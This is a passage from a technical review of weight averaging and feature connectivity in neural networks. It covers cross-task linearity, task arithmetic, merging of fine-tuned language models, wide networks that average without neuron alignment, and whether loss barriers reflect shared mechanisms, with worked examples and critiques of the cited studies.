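In the two smaller settings, they trained the networks themselves, with one epoch each of pretraining and fine-tuning on the digits and ten each on CIFAR-100. They measured the interpolation gap and the length coefficient at α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The interpolation gaps were close to 0, clearly smaller than the A–B gaps, and the coefficients were close to 1. As in the 2023 paper, the values appear only in charts. The paper gives 20,000 test images per pair in both settings, which can't be right for CIFAR-100, whose entire test set has 10,000.

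These charts lack the baseline from unconnected networks that was the strongest part of the 2023 evidence. An experiment that varies the amount of pretraining partly fills this gap.

### Averaging weights and averaging scores

If CTL holds at the output layer, a network with averaged weights should give the same class scores as an ensemble that runs the original networks separately and averages their scores. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 20 publicly available ViT-B/32 networks trained on ImageNet with different settings. For each of the 1,140 possible sets of three networks, they compared the accuracy of the weight-averaged network with that of the ensemble on 10,000 images. The two accuracies were linearly correlated.

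This correlation is weak evidence for CTL, because three good networks would tend to give a good result with either method. The feature measurements are more direct evidence. Zhou and colleagues used five networks fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and ten on ImageNet, and found that the features of the averaged network were close in direction and length to the average of the individual networks' features.

They also proved that CTL extends from pairs to any number of networks if it is *transitive*, meaning that whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. Based on their measurements, they conjecture that it is. But it can't be transitive for all networks. One counterexample is a network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. The pretrained network B has weights (1, 1), and fine-tuning changes them to (2, 1) in A and (1, 2) in C. A and C each differ from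 B in only one weight, so every feature interpolates exactly between B and either of them. For an input of 1, A and C both output 2, but the network with their average weights, (1.5, 1.5), outputs 2.25. The outputs differ because fine-tuning changed the first layer in A and the second in C.

### Adding and subtracting fine-tuning changes

*Task arithmetic* is a way of combining fine-tuned networks. The *task vector* of network A is the change that fine-tuning made to its weights, τ_A = A − θ₀, where θ₀ is the pretrained weights. Multiplying the sum of two networks' task vectors by a suitable number λ and adding the result to θ₀ often gives one network that can do both tasks. Subtracting a task vector removes the corresponding ability and leaves most others intact.

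CTL describes what addition does to the features, because the new network is the midpoint of two others:

θ₀ + λ(τ_A + τ_B) = ½(θ₀ + 2λτ_A) + ½(θ₀ + 2λτ_B)

Its features should therefore be the average of the features of those two networks, each of which contains only one task vector. With λ = ½, the two networks are A and B themselves. Subtraction works in a similar way. The pretrained network is the midpoint of θ₀ + λτ_A and θ₀ − λτ_A, so CTL implies

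f^(ℓ)(θ₀ − λτ_A) ≈ f^(ℓ)(θ₀) − [f^(ℓ)(θ₀ + λτ_A) − f^(ℓ)(θ₀)]

Subtracting the task vector from the weights subtracts what fine-tuning added to the features. Zhou and colleagues report that both relations hold approximately in the vision transformers and in T5. According to the labels on their charts, the endpoints for these tests lie only 40% of the way from the pretrained to the fine-tuned weights, so the tests cover smaller changes than full fine-tuning makes.

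CTL doesn't explain why a network with averaged features should be able to do both tasks. To test this, Zhou and colleagues ran images through two ViT-B/32 networks, each with one task vector, averaged their features at the ninth block, and passed the result to the remaining blocks of the pretrained network. This hybrid did comparably well on both tasks, while using one network's features gave good results only on that network's task, so the averaged features in these networks carry information about both tasks. In ViT-L/14, subtracting the fine-tuning change from the features at block 19 sharply lowered accuracy on the target task and barely affected the pretraining task.

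The merged network's features often carry less information about a task than the original features. On a traffic-sign dataset, *SyMerge* (2024) reports an accuracy of 98.7% for the fine-tuned network and 75.1% for a network merged by task arithmetic. Even exact Cross-Task Linearity (CTL) would not rule out such a drop in accuracy. For a convex loss, it only guarantees that the merged network's loss on each task is at most the average of the two original networks' losses. If those losses are 0.1 and 4, the limit is 2.05, not much better than the 2.30 of random guessing among ten classes.

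The same distinction applies to *weight disentanglement*, an ideal in which each task vector changes the network's behaviour only on its own task. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) proposed it as the condition for task arithmetic to work. Zhou and colleagues prove that CTL, if transitive, splits the merged network's output into a sum with one term for each task vector. But the proof doesn't show that task A's term is zero on task B's inputs, so the task vectors' effects can still interfere.

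### The role of pretraining

Zhou and colleagues pretrained ResNet-18 for 0 to 20 epochs and fine-tuned for ten epochs each time. As pretraining got longer, the interpolation gap shrank and the length coefficients moved towards 1. When they fixed pretraining at ten epochs and varied fine-tuning, the gap rose slightly after the first epoch, and longer fine-tuning had little further effect.

They also varied how similar the tasks were, using groups of ten ImageNet classes. Mixing pretraining images into both fine-tuning sets reduced the gap, while making the two fine-tuning sets more similar made almost no difference. In these experiments, the gap depends mainly on how well pretraining prepared the network for the new tasks.

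Another possible explanation is that a well-prepared network needs smaller weight changes to learn a new task, and smaller changes would reduce the gap by themselves. The experiments did not hold the distance between the fine-tuned networks fixed, so they can't separate the two explanations.

### A bound from flatness and distance

Zhou and colleagues' theoretical result makes distance explicit. Let f be a smooth function of the weights that returns a single number, and let M be an upper limit on the size of its second derivatives at a reference point θ₀. Then

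|f(αA + (1 − α)B) − αf(A) − (1 − α)f(B)| ≤ ½ α(1 − α) M ‖A − B‖² + E

where E contains terms that depend on the cubes of the distances to θ₀. To obtain it, one expands f around θ₀ at all three points. The constant and linear terms cancel exactly, because the interpolated weights are the same weighted average of A and B as the function values. The leading term that remains is the curvature of f along the line from A to B. Halving the distance divides it by four, and a flatter function, with a smaller M, also brings the two sides closer together.

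The bound has several limits as an explanation of CTL. It covers one output number, whereas a layer has hundreds of features. Networks with ReLUs don't have the smooth derivatives it requires. For networks far from θ₀, the term E may be larger than the rest.

The experimental check also provides little evidence about features, because Zhou and colleagues chose the loss as f. For ResNet-20 networks fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 with different settings, they measured the difference between the midpoint loss and the average of the endpoint losses. The product of curvature and squared distance accounted for 90.3% of the variation in this difference, compared with 78.2% for curvature alone and 83.9% for distance alone. These results support a claim about loss barriers between networks trained on one task, similar to the formula of Singh and colleagues, which has the same factor of ⅛ at the midpoint.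 They do not show whether the bound predicts feature gaps between networks trained on different tasks.

### How much follows from small weight changes?

Any smooth function is approximately linear over a small enough region. In the two-weight example, fine-tuning changed a weight by 1 and the discrepancy at the midpoint was 0.25. If it changes a weight by only 0.1, the discrepancy is 0.0025. So if fine-tuning moves the weights very little, CTL could follow from smoothness alone and have no special connection to pretraining.

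Small changes from fine-tuning can also make the measurements look better than they should. Suppose the pretrained features have length 10, and fine-tuning adds a change of length 1 in A and another in B, at right angles to the pretrained features and to each other. If merging destroys both changes, the merged network has exactly the pretrained features. Their cosine with the average of A's and B's features is 0.998, the length coefficient is 0.995, and the interpolation gap is only a quarter of the A–B gap. By Zhou and colleagues' measures, the merged network nearly satisfies CTL, although it has lost everything A and B learned in fine-tuning.

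A stricter test would subtract the pretrained features first and compare only the changes, but Zhou and colleagues did not do this. Their comparison with the A–B gap shows that A and B have different features, but not that the merged network keeps what fine-tuning added. The long fine-tuning runs are slightly better evidence against the trivial explanation, if longer training moved the weights further.

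Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Watch Where You Linearize*, provide a control for distance itself. They used ViT-B/32 networks fine-tuned on six image tasks and added 20% of B's task vector to network A. They then compared the actual change in A's class scores with a linear forecast, computed from the derivative of the scores in the direction of τ_B. They took this derivative at different points in weight space:

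| Where they took the derivative | Distance from A | Cosine between forecast and actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 0.949 |
| A after a random shift | Length of τ_A | 0.945 |
| Partway from A to a third fine-tuned network | Length of τ_A | 0.461 |
| Pretrained network | Length of τ_A | 0.122 |

The forecast holds for the random shift but fails for the pretrained network, although both are equally far from A. So the network is nearly linear over this distance in a random direction but strongly nonlinear along the direction in which fine-tuning moved it. The derivative had almost finished turning away from its initial direction within about 50 training steps, when the weights had covered only a fifth of their final distance.

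This is hard to reconcile with Zhou and colleagues' broader conjecture that pretrained networks act roughly as linear maps from weights to features. If the scores were linear in the weights throughout the region around θ₀, A and B, adding τ_B would have the same effect on the pretrained network as on A. But the two effects are almost unrelated in Hidekel and Raviv's networks. The measurements don't conflict, because CTL compares whole feature vectors, including the large part that all the networks share, while Hidekel and Raviv compare only changes in the scores.

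Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues had found that a fine-tuned network's linear approximation at the pretrained weights performed worse than the network itself. Zhou and colleagues reply that CTL is only an approximate linearity, observed in the original networks. That reply is fair, but it also means that small weight changes don't fully explain CTL. Fine-tuning moves networks far enough for the simplest linear approximation to become inaccurate, yet their features still interpolate well by the measures Zhou and colleagues used.

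### Merged language models

Zhou and colleagues left large language models to future work. *Leveraging Submodule Linearity Enhances Task Arithmetic Performance in LLMs* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned on mathematics, coding and translation. It used the stricter test, which subtracts the pretrained model's features before comparing. The merged models' feature changes were closer to the sum of the individual changes than those changes were to each other, which agrees with CTL. But the discrepancies were much larger for whole models than for single layers, attention blocks or feed-forward blocks. Interpolating between the pretrained model and a single fine-tuned one showed the same difference, and nearly all the whole models were not satisfactorily linear.

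The good results for single blocks have the same limitation as the results from averaging one layer at a time. Dai and colleagues gave every version of a block the same inputs, collected from the pretrained model, so errors from earlier layers couldn't build up.

Dai and colleagues also showed that the lack of linearity has practical drawbacks. If features are linear in the task vectors, a formula gives the best multiplier for each. They applied this formula to the whole model and then to each layer separately. The table shows average task scores.

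| Merged tasks | Task arithmetic | Formula for whole model | Formula for each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and translation, 7B | 54.7 | 13.4 | 49.8 |
| Mathematics and translation, 13B | 64.7 | 18.9 | 66.1 |
| Coding and translation, 13B | 53.2 | 15.8 | 52.4 |
| All three, 13B | 48.2 | 50.7 | 50.8 |

Assuming linearity for the whole model usually ruined the merge, though not when all three tasks were merged at 13B. Near-linearity also didn't guarantee a good merge. Individual attention heads were close to linear, but choosing a multiplier for each head gave only 22.6 on the three-task merge.

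In *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, Zhu (2026) measured CTL in merges of Qwen2.5-1.5B models fine-tuned on six tasks, including code, safety and translation. The cosines were between 0.93 and 0.98 for every pair of tasks. A cosine of 0.93 is an angle of about 22 degrees, which is a looser match than "approximately equal" suggests. The cosines didn't help predict which pairs would interfere, because they were high for all pairs.

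Zhu therefore studied the part that CTL leaves over. Let h₀, h_A, h_B and h_AB be a layer's activations in the base model, in the models with one task vector each, and in the model with both. The *cross-term* is

I = h_AB − h_A − h_B + h₀

and it is zero if the effects of the two task vectors simply add up. About 70% of the cross-term's flow from layer to layer was material passed on from earlier layers, and each late layer amplified what it received by about 8%. When Zhu removed the cross-term at an early layer, the later layers rebuilt it almost completely. Drift away from the averaged features is therefore mostly a product of propagation through the network, as in the merged vision transformers that other researchers studied.

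The departures became severe with more task vectors. Zhu predicted the merged model's next-word probabilities by adding up the task vectors' separate effects, then divided the prediction error by the typical effect of a single task vector. For prompts in the same instruction format, this ratio rose from 0.003 with two task vectors to 0.82 with six.

However, drift from additivity did not cause the merges to fail. In merges whose performance had collapsed, Zhu removed the entire cross-term, which forces the features to add up exactly. The smaller model's score on code did not change, and a model with 7 billion parameters recovered at most 4% of its lost performance. The damage came from the task vectors' separate effects. The amount of drift in late layers did rank four merging methods correctly, with more drift in the worse ones, so it can be a useful sign of a poor merge.

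A merge can fail in this way even when CTL holds exactly, because the average of two useful feature vectors may be useful to neither network. Merging researchers often measure *representation bias*, which *SE-Merging* (2025) defines as the average distance between the merged network's final outputs and those of the network fine-tuned for the task. Under exact CTL, the plain average of two networks has a bias on each task equal to half the average distance between the two networks' outputs.

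Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, found a pattern that fits this account. They used five methods to merge language models fine-tuned on eight standard text tasks. Averaging the weights of eight Qwen2.5-7B models lowered accuracy from 96.0% to 94.5% on sentiment classification, and from 78.9% to 19.7% on a pronoun task where guessing would give 50%. Every method lost at least 44% of the original accuracy on the pronoun task. Across the experiments, collapse correlated strongly with incompatibility between the models' hidden representations and hardly at all with conflicts between their weight changes.

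Cao and colleagues also derive a lower limit on the squared error in the merged features, Δ²·d/(2(d + 1)), where Δ is the largest distance between the models' representations and d is the number of dimensions. This can only be a worst case for many models, because the midpoint between two models is Δ/2 from each, which gives a squared error of Δ²/4, below the stated limit whenever d is greater than 1. The two-model calculation is enough to explain why merging two models with distant features is risky. Cao and colleagues did not measure CTL, so their results don't show whether the features of the collapsed models were close to the average.

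Feature connectivity can therefore hold, at least approximately, between networks trained on different tasks, including pairs for which LMC has no meaning. It constrains the merged network's features, but the later layers may still be unable to use those features for either task.

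## Very wide networks that average well without sharing features

Averaging the weights of independently trained networks of ordinary width badly hurts performance unless their neurons are aligned first. Ito and colleagues (2025) found that most of this damage disappears without alignment if the networks are wide enough. They argue that the features of these wide networks combine by a different rule from LLFC.

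### Widening instead of aligning

Ito and colleagues trained fully connected networks with three hidden layers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and VGG-11 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They multiplied the width of every layer by various factors, then averaged the weights of pairs of independently trained networks without reordering their neurons. Each result is a mean over three pairs.

The averaged network's accuracy rose steadily with width, and the widest averaged networks were about as accurate as the originals. On CIFAR-100, widening the networks also lowered the barrier until it disappeared, even though the original networks were only moderately accurate.

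Widening the networks improved averaging even without reordering their neurons. The number of permutations can't explain this improvement, though researchers had usually explained the benefit of width that way, reasoning that a wider network has more possible orderings and so is more likely to have a good one. Weight matching still lowered the barrier at every width, but only slightly in the widest networks, where the barrier was already low.

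Ito and colleagues also randomly shuffled the neurons of both networks before averaging, and accuracy stayed high. This is weaker support than it seems because the neurons in an independently trained network are already in random order. Shuffling the neurons of two such networks only produces another pair of the same kind.

More width may not always help when networks are aligned. In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan, Li and Wu (2025) analysed networks with one hidden layer that learn to imitate a fixed "teacher" network. As width increases, the barrier that remains after reordering falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern called *double descent*.

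### Two corrections to the averaged network

The loss did not improve as much as the accuracy. Even in wide networks, the averaged network's test loss stayed above that of the original networks, because its class scores were too small and its predictions underconfident. Ito and colleagues calibrated the scores by dividing them by a single number, which they chose using 20% of the test images. They then measured the loss on the other 80%. After calibration, the loss barrier approached zero as width increased.

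Dividing the scores by a number is the same as dividing the last layer's weights and biases by it, which moves the network off the straight line between A and B. Ito and colleagues explicitly count this as LMC. Under the definition used so far, their evidence for LMC is the accuracy, which this calibration doesn't change.

For VGG-11 and ResNet-20, they also recomputed the batch normalization statistics on the training data after averaging. These statistics set the scale of each channel's activations, so recomputing them counteracts variance collapse. The results for these two architectures therefore depend on this correction as well as on weight averaging.

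### Layerwise exponentially weighted connectivity

Ito and colleagues call their rule *layerwise exponentially weighted connectivity* (LEWC). Two networks satisfy it if, for every layer ℓ and every α,

f^(ℓ)(αA + (1 − α)B) = α^ℓ f^(ℓ)(A) + (1 − α)^ℓ f^(ℓ)(B)

LLFC weights the two networks' features by α and 1 − α at every layer. LEWC raises those weights to the power ℓ at layer ℓ, so both shrink with depth, and the smaller one shrinks faster.

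LEWC follows from weak additivity and a condition called *reciprocal orthogonality*. With W_A and W_B for a layer's weights and H_A and H_B for the features it receives in each network, reciprocal orthogonality requires, for every layer after the first,

W_A H_B = 0 and W_B H_A = 0

Each network's weights send the other network's features to zero. The proof is by induction and assumes that the networks have no biases.

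1. At the first layer, both networks receive the same image. The interpolated pre-activations are the average of A's and B's, and weak additivity carries this average through the ReLU. This is LEWC for ℓ = 1.

2. Suppose LEWC holds at layer ℓ − 1. Layer ℓ then receives α^(ℓ−1) H_A + (1 − α)^(ℓ−1) H_B, and multiplying this by the interpolated weights αW_A + (1 − α)W_B gives four products:

α^ℓ W_A H_A + (1 − α)^ℓ W_B H_B + α(1 − α)^(ℓ−1) W_A H_B + (1 − α)α^(ℓ−1) W_B H_A

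3. By reciprocal orthogonality, the last two products are zero. The remaining weights, α^ℓ and (1 − α)^ℓ, do not sum to 1, so weak additivity doesn't apply to them directly. But dividing both by their sum gives an ordinary interpolation, to which it does apply. The ReLU of a positive multiple is the same multiple of the ReLU, so we can then multiply by the sum again. This gives LEWC at layer ℓ.

An interpolated network with L layers outputs the scores α^L s_A + (1 − α)^L s_B, where s_A and s_B are the two original networks' scores. At the midpoint, this is the average of s_A and s_B divided by 2^(L−1), so the midpoint network predicts the same labels as an ensemble that averages the two networks' scores. A fully connected network with three hidden layers has L = 4, so its midpoint scores are an eighth of the ensemble's. The smaller scores change the loss but not the accuracy, so only the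 loss needs calibration.

As α moves away from 1/2, one network's scores quickly dominate. With L = 4 and α = 0.25, A's scores have only 1.2% of the total weight. In a plain network with 20 layers, A's share would be below 2% even at α = 0.45.

### Two networks in one set of neurons

The simplest way to satisfy reciprocal orthogonality is for the two networks to use different neurons. Take two networks with one input, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and one output. Network A uses only the first neuron in each hidden layer. Its weights are 2 from the input to that neuron, 1 from there to the first neuron of the next layer, and 1 from there to the output. All its other weights are zero. Network B has the same weights but uses the second neurons. For the input 1:

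| Network | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 |
| B | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | 2 |
| Interpolated, α = 0.5 | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Averaged features, α = 0.5 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Interpolated, α = 0.25 | (0.5, 1.5) | (0.125, 1.125) | 0.875 |
| Averaged features, α = 0.25 | (0.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 1.5) | 2 |

Averaging halves every weight but keeps the two signal paths separate. Each path passes through three halved weights, so it contributes an eighth of its original output.

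Commutativity fails here. In the second layer, the difference between the weight matrices multiplies the first entry by 1 and the second by −1, and the difference between the incoming features is (2, −2). The product is (2, 2), the largest possible for features of this size, because nothing cancels. Commutativity means that swapping the two networks' features between their layers leaves the sum of the outputs unchanged, whereas reciprocal orthogonality means that each layer outputs zero when given the other network's features.

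Ito and colleagues found in their earlier analysis of weight matching that alignment does little to reduce the distance between two networks' weights. The aligned networks differ from the wide ones in how each network's layers process the other's features, not simply in how far apart their weights are.

Trained networks approach the disjoint case because most neurons in a wide layer hardly respond to any input. Ito and colleagues measured the typical size of each neuron's pre-activations and counted a neuron as inactive if this was less than a hundredth of the layer's largest value. As width grew, the inactive fraction rose and fewer of the remaining neurons were active in both networks. Chance alone would produce this pattern if the number of active neurons grew more slowly than the layer. For example, if each network uses 100 neurons at random, about 20 are active in both when the layer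 has 512 neurons, but only about 5 when it has 2,000.

Reciprocal orthogonality doesn't require disjoint neurons, so Ito and colleagues also tested it directly. They divided the average length of W_A H_B by that of W_A H_A. This ratio fell as width increased in every layer except the first, where both networks receive the same image. They then applied A's weights to the averaged network's features, and the result pointed in nearly the same direction as A's own pre-activations. The averaged network therefore still contains A's signal, and A's weights can extract it with little interference from B's.

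The networks may still have learned the same features, because reciprocal orthogonality concerns only where each network stores them. For example, neuron 7 in A and neuron 1,203 in B could detect the same pattern. When Ito and colleagues applied weight matching to the wide networks, many more of the active neurons overlapped and the commutativity distances became smaller. The same pair of networks can therefore average well whether their active neurons are matched or mostly in different places.

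### The midpoint can't separate the two rules

Ito and colleagues tested LEWC by measuring the cosine between the midpoint network's features and the averaged features. The cosine increased with width in every layer and came close to 1 at the output. But LEWC and LLFC predict the same direction at the midpoint, so this cosine can't distinguish them. The original definition of LLFC lets the scale factor c vary between layers, so if LEWC holds exactly, LLFC also holds at the midpoint, with c = 2^(ℓ−1).

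The two rules predict different directions only away from the midpoint. Ito and colleagues measured accuracy and loss along the whole line, but features only at the midpoint. They consider LLFC unlikely because commutativity fails, but LLFC can hold without commutativity, as it does exactly at the midpoint in the example with disjoint neurons. LLFC fails in that example at α = 0.25, where the second hidden layer's features, (0.125, 1.125), point in a different direction from the averaged features, (0.5, 1.5).

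Even at α = 0.25, the cosine would be a poor way to tell the rules apart. The table assumes that LEWC holds exactly and that A's and B's features are orthogonal and equally long.

| Layer | A's share of the weight under LLFC | A's share under LEWC | Cosine with averaged features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 1 |
| 2 | 25% | 10% | 0.978 |
| 3 | 25% | 3.6% | 0.960 |
| 5 | 25% | 0.4% | 0.950 |

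By layer 5, almost nothing of A remains, but the cosine is still 0.95. It can't fall below 0.949 at any depth, because that is the cosine between B's features alone and the averaged features. The interpolation gap would be 0.05 and the A–B gap 1, so an interpolated network that has practically become B could appear to blend both under the test that Zhou and colleagues used. If A's and B's features overlap, the cosine is even higher.

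A more sensitive test would fit pH_A + qH_B to the interpolated network's features and compare p with q. At α = 0.25, LLFC predicts that q is 3 times p in every layer, while LEWC predicts that it is 243 times p in layer 5. The error of the fit would also measure how much of the interpolated network's features neither network accounts for.

In the fully connected networks, Ito and colleagues found that the length of the features at the midpoint shrank exponentially with depth, as LEWC predicts. This is some evidence against LLFC with c = 1, but not against the version with a scale factor. In VGG-11 and ResNet-20 the length did not shrink exponentially, which they attribute to batch normalization.

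Batch normalization may change more than the length. Suppose two plain networks use disjoint neurons, and each has a batch normalization step before every ReLU. This step standardizes a neuron's pre-activation, multiplies it by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. Suppose also that both learned numbers are zero for neurons that a network doesn't use. For a neuron that only A uses, averaging then has these effects:

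- The pre-activation shrinks, but standardizing it with recomputed statistics removes the shrinkage completely.
- The learned scale and shift become α times A's, so the neuron's feature is α times its value in A.
- The next layer's normalization removes this factor again, so it doesn't compound with depth.

The hidden features are then αH_A + (1 − α)H_B at every α, which is LLFC with c = 1. Only the output layer, which has no normalization, would depart from LLFC, combining the two networks' outputs with coefficients α² and (1 − α)². Real networks won't meet these assumptions exactly, but the calculation shows that convolutional networks could violate commutativity in every layer after the first and still satisfy LLFC in their hidden layers. We won't know whether the wide VGG-11 and ResNet-20 networks follow LEWC, LLFC or neither until someone measures their features away from the midpoint.

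### Dependence on training

Width alone is not enough for networks to average well. The main experiments used an unusually strong *weight decay* of 0.003. Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at every training step, so weights that don't help to reduce the loss fade towards zero. When Ito and colleagues lowered the weight decay to 0.0001, wide VGG-11 and ResNet-20 networks had large barriers at the midpoint. Neither weak additivity nor reciprocal orthogonality held, and the features in deeper layers no longer pointed in the averaged direction.

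They explain this by the rank of the weight matrices. The lower a matrix's rank, the more likely it is that the other network's features have little effect on its output. Earlier research had linked both greater width and stronger weight decay to lower rank. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment varied weight decay, not rank. In one sentence of the appendix, they write that weaker weight decay gives smaller barriers in sufficiently wide networks, but this contradicts the main text and is probably a mistake.

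This sensitivity may explain why Zhou and colleagues could use equally wide, unaligned ResNet-20 networks as their unconnected baseline.

Networks trained with Sophia, an optimizer that uses information about the curvature of the loss, were individually more accurate but averaged less well. Their barriers fell with width but stayed clearly above zero in every setting except MNIST. Ito and colleagues did not retune the training settings for Sophia, so a different weight decay or learning rate might lower the barriers.

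Reciprocal orthogonality doesn't explain every reduction in the barrier. When Ito and colleagues added skip connections or batch normalization to fully connected networks, the barriers became smaller, but the ratio of W_A H_B to W_A H_A hardly changed.

### Giving each neuron a fixed role

Two networks can also average well without alignment for nearly the opposite reason: the same neuron has the same role in both. Bürgin and colleagues call this *neuron identifiability*. They studied architectures in which each layer's weights have the form

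F + D ⊙ W

Here W contains the trained weights, F contains fixed numbers, and D multiplies each trained weight by a fixed factor, often 0 or 1. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. F and D are usually random but are the same for every network with this architecture, while W starts from different random values in each run.

This breaks the permutation symmetry, but that isn't enough to make training assign the same roles every time. Bürgin and colleagues measure how strongly an architecture favours one assignment using the *realization cost*, the smallest length a neuron's trained weights can have while the neuron computes a given function of its inputs. Training tends to favour small weights, especially with weight decay, so a neuron is likely to take on a role it can perform with small weights.

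For example, suppose two neurons have one input each and fixed weights of 3 and −3, and the layer needs one neuron with a total weight (fixed plus trained) of 4 and another with −2. If the first neuron takes the 4, each trained weight is 1, and the sum of their squares is 2. If the neurons swap roles, the trained weights are −5 and 7, and the sum is 74. With fixed weights of zero, the sum is 20 either way, so there is no reason to prefer either assignment.

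A fixed weight helps only if the data reveal it. If the inputs to a layer vary in only k independent directions, differences between the neurons' fixed weights in all other directions have no effect. Bürgin and colleagues proved that for m neurons with random fixed weights of typical size σ, the smallest visible difference between any two neurons scales as

σ √k · m^(−2/k)

They trained networks with 64 neurons per layer on artificial data with five classes, varying k. The table lists this scale for σ = 1, without a constant factor, next to the drop in training accuracy at the midpoint.

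| Directions in the data (k) | Scale of the smallest difference | Drop at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 46.4 points |
| 8 | 1.0 | 15.7 points |
| 32 | 4.4 | 6.1 points |

The order agrees with the theory, and so do the costs of swapping two neurons' roles, as estimated from the trained networks. These swap costs are low for many pairs of neurons at k = 2 but for hardly any at k = 32. However, the accuracy figures in each row come from only two pairs of networks, and changing k also changes the classification task.

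Width has opposite effects in the two explanations. Ito and colleagues argue that extra neurons reduce interference between the networks, while Bürgin and colleagues argue that they make it more likely that two neurons have similar fixed weights and can swap roles. This second effect grows slowly with width unless k is small.

### Evidence from trained networks

Bürgin and colleagues compared ordinary networks with networks in which some weights were fixed, using eight pairs of each kind trained on real images. Fixing weights at zero formally breaks the permutation symmetry, but the barrier stayed high. Fixing them at large random values gave LMC without alignment in fully connected networks on MNIST, and a partial improvement in ResNet-20 networks eight times the standard width on CIFAR-10.

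To check whether the neurons were already matched, they also added up the correlations between paired neurons' activations. With large enough fixed weights, pairing each neuron with the one in the same position gave almost as high a total as the best permutation, while random pairings gave a much lower one. These networks differ in this way from the wide, unaligned ones, whose active neurons are mostly in different positions.

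Fixing some weights at zero can make networks average well on some data. In one experiment, each input contained two numbers, each copied to between one and ten positions, and each neuron had a 15% chance of a trainable connection to any position. Networks averaged well when each number appeared once and badly when there were many copies. With a single copy, only 15% of neurons can receive a given number, so the connections determine which roles each neuron can take. With ten copies, 80% can receive it, and the neurons' roles become interchangeable again.

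Bürgin and colleagues connect this to features through the *chord deviation*, the difference between a layer's interpolated features and its averaged features when both networks give the layer the same input. They consider a ReLU layer with normally distributed inputs, where the trained weights contribute at most β times as much to each neuron's pre-activation as the fixed weights do. Few pre-activations then have opposite signs in the two networks, and the deviation is at most proportional to β^(3/2). With the constants from their proof, the bound is about 9% of the size of the fixed contribution at β = 0.1 and more than 100% at β = 0.5, so the theorem is informative only when the fixed weights dominate.

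The theorem covers one layer at a time, but the same design should help with commutativity in deeper layers. Both networks contain the same F, so it cancels in W_A − W_B and leaves only the trained parts.

They also proved an approximate version of the link from features to loss. If the loss is convex in the scores and changes by at most K per unit of distance between score vectors, the barrier is at most K times the root-mean-square distance between the interpolated network's scores and the average of the two original networks' scores. For cross-entropy, K is √2, so a root-mean-square distance of 0.1 limits the barrier to about 0.14. The distance is zero when LLFC holds exactly at the output with c = 1.

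These results suggest that networks with large fixed weights should satisfy LLFC. However, Bürgin and colleagues report only correlations between neurons, swap costs and accuracy along the line, and not the chord deviation in trained networks. Large fixed weights also limit what a network can learn. Bürgin and colleagues prove that when the trained part stays small, a network with one hidden layer remains close to a model with random features, which can't approximate some functions well.

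That drawback appeared in a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. Fixed weights of typical size 1 raised the midpoint accuracy substantially, but it stayed well below the original networks' accuracy. Increasing the typical size to 2 made training difficult. The method fixes individual entries of the query and key matrices, which may leave some of the attention layers' symmetries intact.

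## Does feature connectivity track shared mechanism better than loss connectivity?

Averaging the weights of two very wide networks can work well even when their active neurons are mostly in different positions, and networks fine-tuned on different tasks can approximately satisfy LLFC. So neither a low barrier nor interpolating features proves that two networks rely on the same properties of the input. Either could still be a useful sign of a shared mechanism if it usually appears in pairs that share one and is usually absent in pairs that don't. Most research on this question has looked at loss barriers.

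### Networks trained on an artificial cue

Lubana and colleagues define mechanisms through interventions, each of which changes only one attribute of an image. A network is invariant to an intervention if the change doesn't raise its loss. Two networks are *mechanistically similar* if they are invariant to the same interventions. Similarity therefore depends on which interventions are on the list. If the list doesn't separate outlines from textures, a network that uses outlines and one that uses textures count as similar.

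Lubana and colleagues added a cue to the training images to obtain networks with known mechanisms. In CIFAR-10, the cue was a 3 × 3 pixel box whose position depended on the class. Networks learn such a simple cue in preference to the object itself. They then tested each network on images with the cue, images without it, images with a random cue, and random images with the correct cue.

For both VGG-13 and ResNet-18, the straight line between a network trained with the cue and one trained without it had a loss barrier, even after activation matching, although a curved path of low loss connected them. This barrier is weak evidence by itself, because networks trained on identical data can have one too. Variance collapse, which also damages averages of aligned ResNet-18 networks trained on the same data, could explain part of the barrier.

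Fine-tuning gives a better comparison because both networks share their early training. Lubana and colleagues trained networks on images with the cue, then for another 100 epochs on images without it. With a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned network stayed linearly connected to the original and still relied on the cue. With a large learning rate, a loss barrier appeared between the two networks and the fine-tuned one stopped using the cue. But a large learning rate also tends to move the weights further, which can create a barrier even if the mechanism stays the same.

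They also built a fine-tuning method that deliberately creates a barrier. It adds two terms to the usual loss on 2,500 clean images. The *barrier term* pushes the loss on cue images towards 1 along the line between the fine-tuned and original networks. The *feature term* reduces the distance between each class's average last-hidden-layer features on images with the cue and on images without it. The table shows test accuracy when 60% of the original training images had the cue.

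| Dataset and method | No cue | Random cue | Correct cue, random image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary fine-tuning | 75.7% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| CIFAR-10, feature term only | 75.8% | 69.3% | 24.4% |
| CIFAR-10, both terms | 74.1% | 73.4% | 8.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary fine-tuning | 44.4% | 12.8% | 85.3% |
| CIFAR-100, feature term only | 44.7% | 17.5% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-100, both terms | 42.7% | 36.4% | 14.6% |

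After ordinary fine-tuning, the networks still followed the cue when it contradicted the image. On CIFAR-100, they mostly stopped following it only when training included the barrier term. On CIFAR-10, the feature term alone produced most of this change. So forcing a barrier can change a network's mechanism, but a large change doesn't always require one.

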